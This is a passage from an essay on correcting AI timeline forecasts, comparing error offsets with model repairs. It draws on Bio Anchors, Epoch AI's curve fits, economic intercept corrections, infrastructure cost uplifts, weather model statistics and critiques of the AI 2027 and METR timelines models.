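Forecasters can at least correct a wrong growth rate within the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had a more basic objection to Bio Anchors. He expected researchers to find some new approach that the model could not represent and that couldn't sensibly be counted as ordinary algorithmic progress.

Reasoning training is the closest thing to such an approach since 2020. Alexander thinks its effect was probably too small to show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, so he doesn't consider it a major cause of Cotra's error. That may be right for a forecast to 2050, but the effect can be large over a couple of years, as Epoch AI found in April 2026 when it tested whether AI progress had sped up.

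The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures: Epoch AI's index of general capability, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. One curve was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another was a line that could bend once, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The remaining five were smooth curves that get steeper over time.

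A flexible curve can fit old data very well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. The researchers fitted the curve to the early results, predicted the later ones, then added one more result to the early group and repeated the process. They mainly compared errors over the following six months. The pair of separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

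An invented example shows why this matters for the choice of correction. Suppose scores on some index rise by 8 points a year. Then developers introduce reasoning training, which adds 5 points at once and raises the yearly gain to 20. Someone who keeps extending the old line makes these errors:

| Years after the change | Old trend | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +25 | −17 |
| 2 | +16 | +45 | −29 |
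| 3 | +24 | +65 | −41 |

An offset of 17 points, based on the first year's error, leaves the second-year forecast 12 points too low and the third-year forecast 24 points too low. A model with the new slope forecasts all three years correctly if the slope lasts.

The curves are not enough to determine whether the current pace will last. Several of the steepening curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not pin down a growth rate. The forecasts they lead to are very different. The line for reasoning models keeps rising at the same pace, while the steepest curve tested, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date. When both fit the data about equally well, a forecaster needs some idea of what is driving progress to choose between them. Epoch AI had the benefit of hindsight, because by 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had mattered. Its method kept later scores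 out of each fit, but that knowledge could still affect the choice of where to divide the models.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the test conditions may explain this, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't been training models for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

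The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. If easy checking is why progress sped up, the model needs different rates of algorithmic progress for different kinds of task, rather than one higher rate for all of them. A forecast of AI's ability to break into computer systems, where an attack either works or doesn't, would then rise more than a forecast of its ability to guide someone through laboratory work, where checking the result can take weeks.

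## The case for applying an offset

Analysts could not make the repair that worked on Bio Anchors until Epoch AI had estimated how fast algorithms were improving. An analyst applying an offset would have needed neither that estimate nor an opinion on chip prices. Earlier forecasts of benchmark scores had been too low, so the analyst would have raised the next ones.

People who disagree about why AI progresses can still use the same offset. Alexander and Yudkowsky find different faults in Bio Anchors, but they can agree on how far off the first MATH forecast was without settling that dispute.

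An offset can also correct for causes that nobody has identified. Economists often face this problem, and Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, note that breaks in economic relationships usually make more sense in retrospect than at the time. Suppose that every year something new adds about 10 points to the scores on some test. One year it is better training data, the next it is reasoning training, and the year after that it is something without a name yet. An analyst who repairs the model after each surprise will still miss the next one, and will forecast about 10 points too low every time. Adding an offset of 10 points corrects for the next surprise, as long as the surprises keep coming at about the same rate.

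An offset also leaves less room for an analyst's motives to influence the correction, because it requires fewer choices than a model with several uncertain inputs. Before the next forecasts come in, the analyst can publish a list of the past forecasts that will count, the unit of error and the method of averaging, and then apply whatever number results.

The analyst needs to choose the past forecasts before calculating the offset, because that choice can determine the result. For example, Prieto's Metaculus questions support raising forecasts only if the analyst singles out the benchmark questions. An analyst who sees the result of each choice before choosing can skew an offset as easily as a model.

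### Calculating the correction

The first step is to collect past forecasts that resemble the new one in subject, forecasters and time horizon. For forecasts of dates, an analyst who averages only the events that have happened will find that forecasters expected them too late, even if the forecasters had no bias. For example, if someone predicted in 2022 that AI would do something in 2035, an analyst in 2026 can measure the error only if AI did it early. It's safer to use scores on fixed dates, or to take every forecast whose predicted date has passed and count the events that still haven't happened as forecast too early.

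The analyst next chooses the unit of error and the type of average. The ordinary mean gives a lot of weight to one large miss. Hypermind's four errors from 2022 have a mean of −11.6 points, mostly because of MATH, but a median of only about −6. An analyst could defend either average, which is another reason to choose beforehand.

The analyst then subtracts the average error from the new forecast and widens the range around it. The invented errors from the introduction will do as an example:

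−30, −10, −25, −15, −20

They have a mean of −20 and a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 7.9 points. Five errors give only a rough estimate of the mean, so the uncertainty about the next forecast is a little larger than the scatter:

7.9 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 8.7 points.

With so few past errors to go on, a 90% range extends 2.13 times this distance in each direction, or about 18 points. A forecast of 50 becomes 70, with a range from 52 to 88. If the forecasters had given a range of 40 to 60, the new range would be almost twice as wide.

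This calculation treats the five errors as independent draws from a bell curve. If they share a cause, as the misses in the 2022 tournament probably did, they amount to fewer than five independent errors, and the range should be even wider.

### Points, years, ratios and odds

An analyst can express the same past misses in at least four ways:

| Form | What to calculate from past forecasts | Corrected forecast |
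|---|---|---|
| Points | b = average of (forecast score − actual score) | new score − b |
| Years | b = average of (forecast date − actual date) | new date − b |
| Ratio | r = average of (actual wait ÷ forecast wait) | today + r × (new date − today) |
| Log-odds | s = the shift that makes past probabilities match how often the events happened | log-odds of the new probability + s |

The choice between expressing past error in years and expressing it as a ratio can matter more than anything else in the procedure. If a forecaster said in 2022 that AI would pass some threshold in 2035, and it did so in 2025, the error is ten years. The ratio of the actual wait to the expected wait is 3/13, or about 0.23.

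Now apply both to a real forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. (The survey's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.) Subtracting ten years gives

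2050 − 10 = 2040.

The ratio gives

2026 + (3/13) × (2050 − 2026) ≈ 2031.5,

or about the middle of 2031. The evidence is the same and the answers are almost nine years apart.

Multiplying the forecast wait by a ratio works better if the forecaster had the wrong growth rate. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors, replacing 2.5-fold growth with 10.7-fold growth multiplies every wait by 0.39, however distant the target is. Subtracting years makes more sense after a single jump, such as a new training method that delivers two years of progress at once without changing the growth rate. The analyst therefore needs a little theory about the cause of the error to choose between the two.

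Subtraction also fails for near dates. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Subtracting ten years gives 2020, which has already passed, while multiplying the four-year wait by 3/13 gives a date about 11 months away. When there are several ratios, the analyst should average their logarithms, so that a wait half as long as expected and one twice as long cancel out. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25 rather than 1.

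Probabilities need the log-odds form, because adding a fixed number of percentage points soon takes them past 100%. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

and adding a constant to them multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose a group gave each of ten events a probability of 20%, and five of them happened. Its odds were 1 to 4 when they should have been 1 to 1, so the correction multiplies odds by four, which is a shift of 1.39 in log-odds. A new forecast of 10% becomes 31%, and one of 80% becomes 94%.

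The same shift happens to turn 2.3%, the superforecasters' probability for Olympiad gold in 2025, into 8.6%, the domain experts' probability. An analyst can't set the shift from the tournament's four AI outcomes alone, though, because the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that forecasters gave to what happened, and a proper calculation also needs the probabilities of things that didn't happen.

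Log-odds can be useful for test scores too, since scores can't exceed 100%. The first MATH forecast was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, a difference of 1.94 in log-odds. Adding that to Steinhardt's forecast of about 70% for the following year gives 94%, whereas adding the miss in percentage points gives an impossible 108%. The best score that year was 69.6%, so any upward offset would have made the forecast less accurate.

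### What economists learned from adding back errors

Economic forecasters have used offsets for decades. They call them intercept corrections, because adding a model's recent errors back to its new forecasts has the same effect as changing the constant term, or intercept, in its equations. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows when this helps.

A much simpler model than theirs is enough to show the main result. Some quantity varies around a mean μ:

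yₜ = μ + εₜ,

where εₜ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The forecaster knows μ and forecasts μ every year. Then the mean rises by δ, and the forecaster doesn't notice. In year T, after the rise, the error is

eₜ = μ − (μ + δ + εₜ) = −δ − εₜ, with t = T.

The forecaster subtracts this error from the next forecast, which becomes μ + δ + ε for year T. The outcome a year later is μ + δ plus that year's noise. The rise δ appears in both, so it cancels, and the new error is

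(noise in year T) − (noise in year T + 1).

The corrected forecast's error averages zero, so the offset has removed the whole bias even though no one knows why the mean rose. But the error now contains two years of noise, which doubles its variance from σ² to 2σ².

The average squared error counts both bias and scatter, so it shows whether removing the bias is worth the added scatter. It is δ² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, where δ is the size of the rise and σ is the typical size of the noise. The correction therefore helps if the rise is larger than the typical noise. Averaging the last m errors instead of using only the latest lowers the variance from 2σ² to σ² × (1 + 1/m), provided all m came after the rise. If only one of four did, the correction offsets only a quarter of the rise.

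Everything changes if the mean rises after the forecaster has made the forecast. The past errors then contain only noise and no trace of δ. The corrected forecast misses the rise entirely, just as the uncorrected one does, and has extra noise as well. With noise of 10 points and a rise of 20, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is as follows:

| | No correction | Latest error | Average of four errors |
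|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rose before all the errors used | 22.4 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Mean didn't change | 10.0 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Mean rose after the forecast | 22.4 | 24.5 | 22.9 |

Averaging four errors looks worthwhile here, because it halves the typical error if the rise has already happened and adds only about a point if it hasn't. A forecaster who applies an offset to AI forecasts is betting that the top row applies, meaning that whatever made past forecasts too low had already begun when forecasters made them and is still going on.

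Clements and Hendry also tried intercept corrections on British data. They fitted a model of wages, prices and unemployment to the years up to 1979, when Margaret Thatcher came to power, and used it to forecast up to three years ahead from every quarter between then and late 1992. The long-run relationship between the three seems to have changed in the 1980s, and the model kept pulling its forecasts back towards the old one. They then corrected the wage and price forecasts with the average of the latest four quarterly errors. Combining the bias and scatter they found gives these typical errors, in per cent:

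| Forecast | Wages, no correction | Wages, corrected | Prices, no correction | Prices, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Two years ahead | 8.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Three years ahead | 9.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

A year ahead, the correction improved the forecasts of both wages and prices. Three years ahead, it barely improved the wage forecasts and made the price forecasts much worse. It reduced the bias, for wages from 8.9% to 4.1%, but more than doubled the scatter. The forecasters applied the same correction again in every quarter of the forecast, so any noise in it could build up over the three years.

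The errors from forecasts one quarter ahead were of little use for correcting forecasts 12 quarters ahead, which is a problem for anyone hoping to correct a forecast of AGI. An analyst who uses errors from one- to three-year AI forecasts to correct a 24-year forecast is attempting something more ambitious. If the correction is a ratio, any mistake in the estimated error is also multiplied by the length of the wait.

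A simpler model, which ignored the long-run relationship and forecast only from recent changes, did better than the corrected model beyond about ten quarters. Similarly, individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the number of slow-moving quantities among the 38 questions, so the result may not apply to AI. Still, anyone proposing an offset should check that it beats extrapolating the recent trend.

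### Roads, railways and the weather

The best evidence that offsets work in practice comes from construction. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners go wrong by concentrating on the details of their own project and would do better to look at how similar projects had turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg later built this into a method for large public works. Planners collect past projects of the same type (the reference class), work out how far each went over budget, and add a percentage based on those overruns (the uplift) to the new estimate.

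Because the method uses the whole distribution of past overruns, it also lets a planner choose a level of risk. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, gives Flyvbjerg's figures for railways. Planners had to add 40% to the first estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to cut the chance of an overrun to 10%. The 40% corrects for bias, and the additional 28 percentage points are a safety margin.

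HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to judging spending proposals, requires British officials to make such adjustments. They measure the average error in past forecasts for similar proposals and raise the new cost estimate, then lower the adjustment as they prevent specific risks. Departments without their own records can use generic figures from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. The starting uplift for capital costs is 24% for a standard building, 66% for unusual civil engineering such as an innovative railway, and 200% for equipment and development, a category that includes software and "leading edge projects". In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), unusual infrastructure estimated at £100 million therefore enters the appraisal at £166 million.

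Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined what happened after the Treasury made the method compulsory in 2003. Before that, 50 large British public projects had gone over budget by an average of 38%. For 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, the average overrun was 5%. The government had aimed for an even chance of staying within budget, and 62% of these projects stayed within theirs.

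Individual projects varied widely around the average. One cost 58% less than its budget, another cost 176% more, and the standard deviation was about 40 percentage points. The uplifts removed most of the bias but left a lot of scatter, which an offset can't be expected to remove. They may even have been slightly too large for a typical project, since the median project came in almost 5% under budget and a few large overruns pulled up the mean.

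The drop from 38% to 5% probably overstates the effect. The earlier figure comes from another study with a wider mix of projects, and Park couldn't consult the original records because the government no longer held them. Park also left out cancelled projects. A comparison with the United States helps a little to rule out better building methods as the only cause, since those would presumably have helped both countries. American planners used computer simulation, without a reference class, to set budgets meant to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them. Overruns are also measured against the budget, so a larger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same, and available money tends to get spent.

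Construction also tests the claim that offsets leave less room for motivated choices. Local officials may deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. Park reports that Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little in such cases, while Kahneman thought it would still work if an independent body carried out the check, because it relies on past results rather than the reasoning of the people who want the money. The British results favour Kahneman, but Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies warning that sponsors who know an uplift is coming can lower their first estimate to make room for it. AI forecasters who know about an offset could adjust their numbers too, perhaps with better intentions.

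Most studies in the review found that reference classes improved cost estimates, but there were exceptions. In Iceland, road planners' forecasts were already good enough that one researcher saw no clear reason to switch. A long study of a large Danish public project found no improvement. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, the method would have stopped some bad dams and some good ones, with no overall economic gain. The hydropower result also matters for warnings about dangerous capabilities, because a correction that is right on average can still lead to a wrong decision in a particular case.

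Weather services correct their computer models in a similar way. A model that divides the map into squares several kilometres wide uses the average height of the ground in each, so it may make a valley town too cold night after night. Meteorologists compare the model's past output for the town with thermometer readings and fit a line:

corrected temperature = a + b × model temperature.

Meteorologists correct a weather model's forecasts by fitting a line to its past forecasts and the observed weather. The corrected forecast is a + b times the model's forecast, so if b is 1, the correction is a plain offset of a. They fit separate lines for different places, seasons and lead times. The US National Weather Service has used this method, called model output statistics, since the 1970s. Meteorologists often know roughly why a model is wrong about a valley, but they don't need to know this to correct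 the forecast.

A weather model that runs twice a day makes about 730 forecasts a year for the same town and the same distance ahead, and each one comes due within days. Meteorologists can therefore estimate the correction precisely and will soon notice if it stops working. When they change the model, its old errors no longer apply, but they can run the new version on past weather and measure its errors. People who forecast AI can't be retested on past events in this way, because they already know what happened.

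Construction planners have fewer past cases than meteorologists, but they still have many. One study in the review compared 25 Hong Kong road projects with 863 similar ones. The 2022 tournament produced only four AI outcomes, and all four may have had the same cause. Road projects also resemble one another more than AI thresholds do. Writing a school history essay, winning Olympiad gold and helping a virologist have little in common apart from being done by an AI system.

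Planners have the same trouble with projects that are rare or entirely new. For a fusion power plant, which nobody has built, some researchers recommend a reference class of other projects about as novel and complex. An analyst could similarly collect forecasts of other new technologies to use for AGI. But the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so an offset based on that class could easily make the AGI forecast later.

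### Published errors, unadjusted forecasts

The organisations that run AI forecasting surveys already collect most of the data needed to calculate an offset. In the surveys discussed here, they publish the past errors but do not adjust the new forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to making a correction. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, which meant solving five problems in a set of only 15. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comments that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress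 and points to similar errors in the 2022 tournament, but it reports the medians without adjusted figures.

The next spring the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the December forecasts, and again leaves them unchanged. That is reasonable for a survey, which is meant to record what people think. But a government official who reads the headline figure of 2050 for AGI has to decide alone how much to adjust it for the panel's track record.

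In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI development, invites people to take a new survey and reports how accurate the last one was. The combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The group changes its own forecasts in response to new evidence. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Epoch AI, in its review of forecasts for 2025, argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't "update much from overshooting", though some individuals might have reason to.

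These results would give very different offsets. The people in the 2025 survey mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon, and their benchmark forecasts needed almost no correction. An offset from the 2022 tournament would have raised those forecasts and made them less accurate.

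## Whether the causes of error can be found before the outcome

An analyst who knew which part of a forecasting model was wrong could correct it and would have little use for an offset. Defenders of offsets doubt that anyone knows this in time. They argue that the faulty input in Bio Anchors, algorithmic progress, looks obvious in 2026 only because Epoch AI has since measured what Cotra had to guess. Defenders of repair answer that Cotra admitted she had studied this input least, so readers in 2020 already knew where to look.

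### What the early critics of Bio Anchors noticed

Cotra also wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to slow down the measured rate of progress, and that she expected many readers to change her figure. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this admission and pointed out that her forecast for algorithms came from a single paper on image recognition. But according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this was almost an aside to Nostalgebraist's main complaint, which was that the model assumed Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computing, would continue indefinitely. The forecast now looks too late, and a modeller who acted on that complaint would have made it later still by assuming slower progress in chips.

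In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* came closer to finding the causes of error before the outcome. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would take 2 to 3.5 years to become twice as efficient. Hobbhahn shortened this to 1.3–1.6 years, and his version of the model gave a median date for transformative AI of about 2036 instead of 2052.

That repair came years before the outcome, but it was less successful than it looks. His rate implies that efficiency improves by 54% to 70% a year, whereas Epoch AI's later figure was 200%. His rate is roughly the one in the image-recognition study before Cotra lowered it. Using it in the simplified version of Bio Anchors moves the date only from 2050 to about 2045. Much of the rest of his 16-year shift came from assuming that transformative AI needs less computation and from changing the weights on the biological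 comparisons.

Algorithmic progress was one of about ten disagreements on Hobbhahn's list. He also expected the price of computation to fall more slowly than Cotra assumed, but he later withdrew that objection because his figures were for a more precise kind of arithmetic than AI developers normally use. An analyst who read Cotra and Hobbhahn in 2022 would have known that the figure for algorithms was doubtful and probably too low, but not that it was too low by a factor of six or seven, or that it mattered more than everything else on the list.

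Even the right figure might not have fixed the forecast. A reader commenting on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the answer beforehand, and that if Cotra had used the correct rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted some other input, without meaning to deceive anyone, until the date sounded reasonable again. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to his article, similarly charged that institutions can commission a 169-page report and sincerely arrive at a conclusion that doesn't shock them.

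The reply on the blog, apparently from Alexander himself, was that Cotra could have changed little in her model, since only one study of algorithmic progress existed and her other inputs were about right. But Cotra knew of a second study, covering six fields, and chose not to examine it in detail. The first reader also pointed out that when Cotra later moved her own forecast earlier, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So the model had enough adjustable inputs to give an earlier date. Nobody can establish whether she would have used them to keep the date late, and the reader admitted that the theory is hard to falsify. The possibility is still a good reason for modellers to commit to a repair before they see the resulting date.

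Yudkowsky's objection was more like an offset. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that forecasters succeed only by finding the rare things they can predict without knowing most of the concrete details. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* describes much of his case as an appeal to a reference class of earlier forecasts that also started from biology. But at least one of those forecasts was too early rather than too late. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) recounts that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, which was at least 16 years too early. An offset based on that error would have moved Cotra's date from 2050 to 2066 or later.

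His stronger objection was that the model couldn't represent new approaches. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* explains why a missing cause matters so much in an estimate that multiplies several guesses together. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, some too high and some too low, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or a little under five. Leaving out a cause can make the result wrong by any amount. The post's example is the extra computation that reasoning models use to work out an answer. Cotra couldn't warn readers about a number she hadn't thought to include, as she could about one she had hardly researched.

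### The AI 2027 model and its bug

By 2025, forecasters had five more years of data and could include causes that Cotra had left out, such as AI speeding up AI research. One well-known attempt was the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The model estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

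The simpler of its two versions starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. AI's help with AI research brings that date closer.

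A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique in June 2025. Titotal objected that the 45 months don't depend on how capable AI is at the start. Someone reran the model with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. Titotal also objected that the forecasters had entered the 10% as a fixed number, although the results depend heavily on it. In the more complicated version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, they had fitted a curve to scores on a research engineering test, but the simulations used dates they had entered by hand.

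METR's 11 data points also could not determine the shape of the curve. Titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each, and both matched the data about equally well. The time horizon reaches infinity by 2030 on one curve and is a few months on the other.

Titotal then ran the model backwards. For 2022 it gave AI research a speed of about 0.6, where 1 means no help from AI, as if chatbots had been getting in the researchers' way. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The cause turned out to be a bug. To find the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the current speed-up, 1.1, and the final one, 8.5, which is about 3.1. The authors had meant to average only the part above 1:

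1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. After the forecasters also made corrections from a second critic and some improvements of their own, the median under one set of parameters had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. They paid both critics $500.

They defended the curve, however, arguing that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on its time horizon, so if developers can build one with finite computation, the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. They answered the nanosecond example by saying that anyone who starts the model from a much lower time horizon should also start it with a longer doubling time. Both replies are reasonable and support a curve that steepens eventually, but they don't show that each doubling takes 10% less time, starting now.

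The bug is the clearest case so far of somebody finding an error before the outcome, here the arrival of a superhuman coder. It took about two months, and titotal could find it because the code contradicted its authors' own beliefs about the past. But a wrong belief about the future, such as the 10%, is much harder to catch this way.

### One year of results

In early 2026 the authors compared the scenario with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, they had predicted 85% by the middle of the year, and the best score was 74.5%. That is an error of +10.5 points, so an offset from the years when forecasters expected too little would have made it worse. (The scenario was faster than the authors' own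 median forecasts, so the 65% doesn't measure their bias.)

The overall figure is averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, don't dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%.

The forecast for coding time horizons can be graded in two ways. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with the scenario, because that graph contained an error. The first comparison suggests that the forecast needs no correction, and the second suggests that it was much too fast. Someone calculating an offset would have to decide whether to treat the simulation or the published curve as the forecast.

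Even the 1.04 says very little about whether the curve steepens. Here is how the two assumptions compare from the same starting point of 15 minutes, before any speed-up from AI research:

| Months after the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

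After a year the curves differ by about 20 minutes, which the noise in METR's measurements can easily hide. After three years, one curve gives a week and a half of work and the other about five years.

### Two newer models

The AI Futures Project didn't wait for the curves to separate. In December 2025 it replaced the model, and with typical parameters the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

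| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computation that experiments need | 1 year later |

Only about 0.6 years of the change came from new data, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. More than four years came from reconsidering the model. For instance, the forecasters realised that the old model assumed further efficiency gains never get harder to find. They found several such faults without waiting for the outcome, which supports repairing the model, but a sceptic can reply that another round of reconsidering could move the forecast just as far.

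The forecasters seem to share some of that worry, because they adjusted the new model's results by hand. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model and was glad he did. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. These adjustments resemble an offset, except that they rest on judgement instead of an average of past errors, and they make the forecast later. Kokotajlo's median was back to 2029 by early 2026, before its move to mid-2028. Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

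Thomas Kwa of METR thought the new model was too complicated. It has 33 parameters, and changing just one of them, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It models the share, f, of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes people do the rest. Human effort then accomplishes 1/(1 − f) times as much, which is twice as much when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as much when it does 99%.

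Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute / E),

where E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks and v is how quickly greater capability turns into automation. A rough calculation shows how much depends on v. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, fivefold from algorithms and 2.6-fold from computation. The wait until 99% is then

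t = (ln 99 − ln 0.6) / (v × ln 13) ≈ 2 / v years.

Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which gives a wait of 3 to 8.4 years and a date between early 2029 and mid-2034. In the full model, growth rates change over time, and the median date is in the middle or second half of 2032.

Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which one matters, but its value remains just as uncertain. Kwa describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses, some taken from other forecasting models, so agreement with those models is weak evidence. Kwa nonetheless thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. A commenter on the version posted to the LessWrong forum, *A simpler AI timelines model*, found such confidence in 99% automation before 2040 implausible.

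Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably impossible, because the model is mainly about AI automating AI research and there was hardly any of that before 2025. Some inputs can still be checked as time passes. Kwa's range for January 2026 implied that AI was making researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive. By July, according to METR's *Notes*, Kwa was arguing that coding agents alone were more than doubling the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic, based on how much code its staff produced. That is compatible with a share that started within the range and then rose, but the estimate is indirect and covers only one company.

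### What public data can't settle

Both of the newer models need a rate at which effective compute turns into ability. In August 2026, Fabricio Costa argued in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that this rate can't be estimated from public data without strong assumptions. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but wrote the paper instead because the necessary data hardly overlap.

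Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample, only seven have both an estimate of training computation and a 50% time horizon from METR. The 35 systems that anyone can download all have computation estimates, but none has a METR time horizon. Among the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a computation estimate, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who fits a trend to the seven complete cases has to assume they resemble the rest. That assumption is doubtful because companies choose what to disclose and newer systems are the most likely to lack data.

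The measuring scale also changed. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its time horizon tests, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold (2^1.206) increase on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old scale would therefore become about 5.8 months on the new scale, with no change in the AI systems. With so few systems, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5.0 to 6.9 months. Other sources are little help in checking this, because METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit.

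This undermines repairs that depend on the link between computation and ability, such as those to Kwa's v or to the rate at which time horizons grow with effective compute in the AI Futures model. It also undermines new estimates of algorithmic progress, since nobody can tell how much of an improvement came from better algorithms without knowing how much computation went into the system. Algorithmic progress is the input Cotra got wrong, and a forecaster outside the companies may now find it harder to correct. Repairs to spending or chip prices are safer because other records exist, and fixing a bug needs no new data. Costa's sample is a selection. AI companies also know far more about their own systems, so they may be able to make repairs that outsiders can't.

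### A fair test of a repair

Because an analyst can nearly always explain a miss afterwards, a repair should count as successful only if she states it in advance and it then improves forecasts of later results. She would have to publish forecasts from the old model, the repaired model and a plain trend line on the same day. The trend line matters because a repair can improve a model and still not make it worth using, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a trend line. Suppose the old model forecasts a score of 50, the repaired model 62 and the trend line 68, and the outcome is 70. The repair has cut the error from 20 points to 8, but the trend line is off by only 2.

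Hobbhahn's changes to Bio Anchors meet the first condition, since he published them before most of the relevant data existed. His figure for algorithms was closer than Cotra's to the later measurements, but his figure for hardware was further away. Neither version made a forecast whose date has passed, so nobody can yet compare their accuracy with that of a trend line. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models fails the first condition, since the researchers drew it with hindsight.

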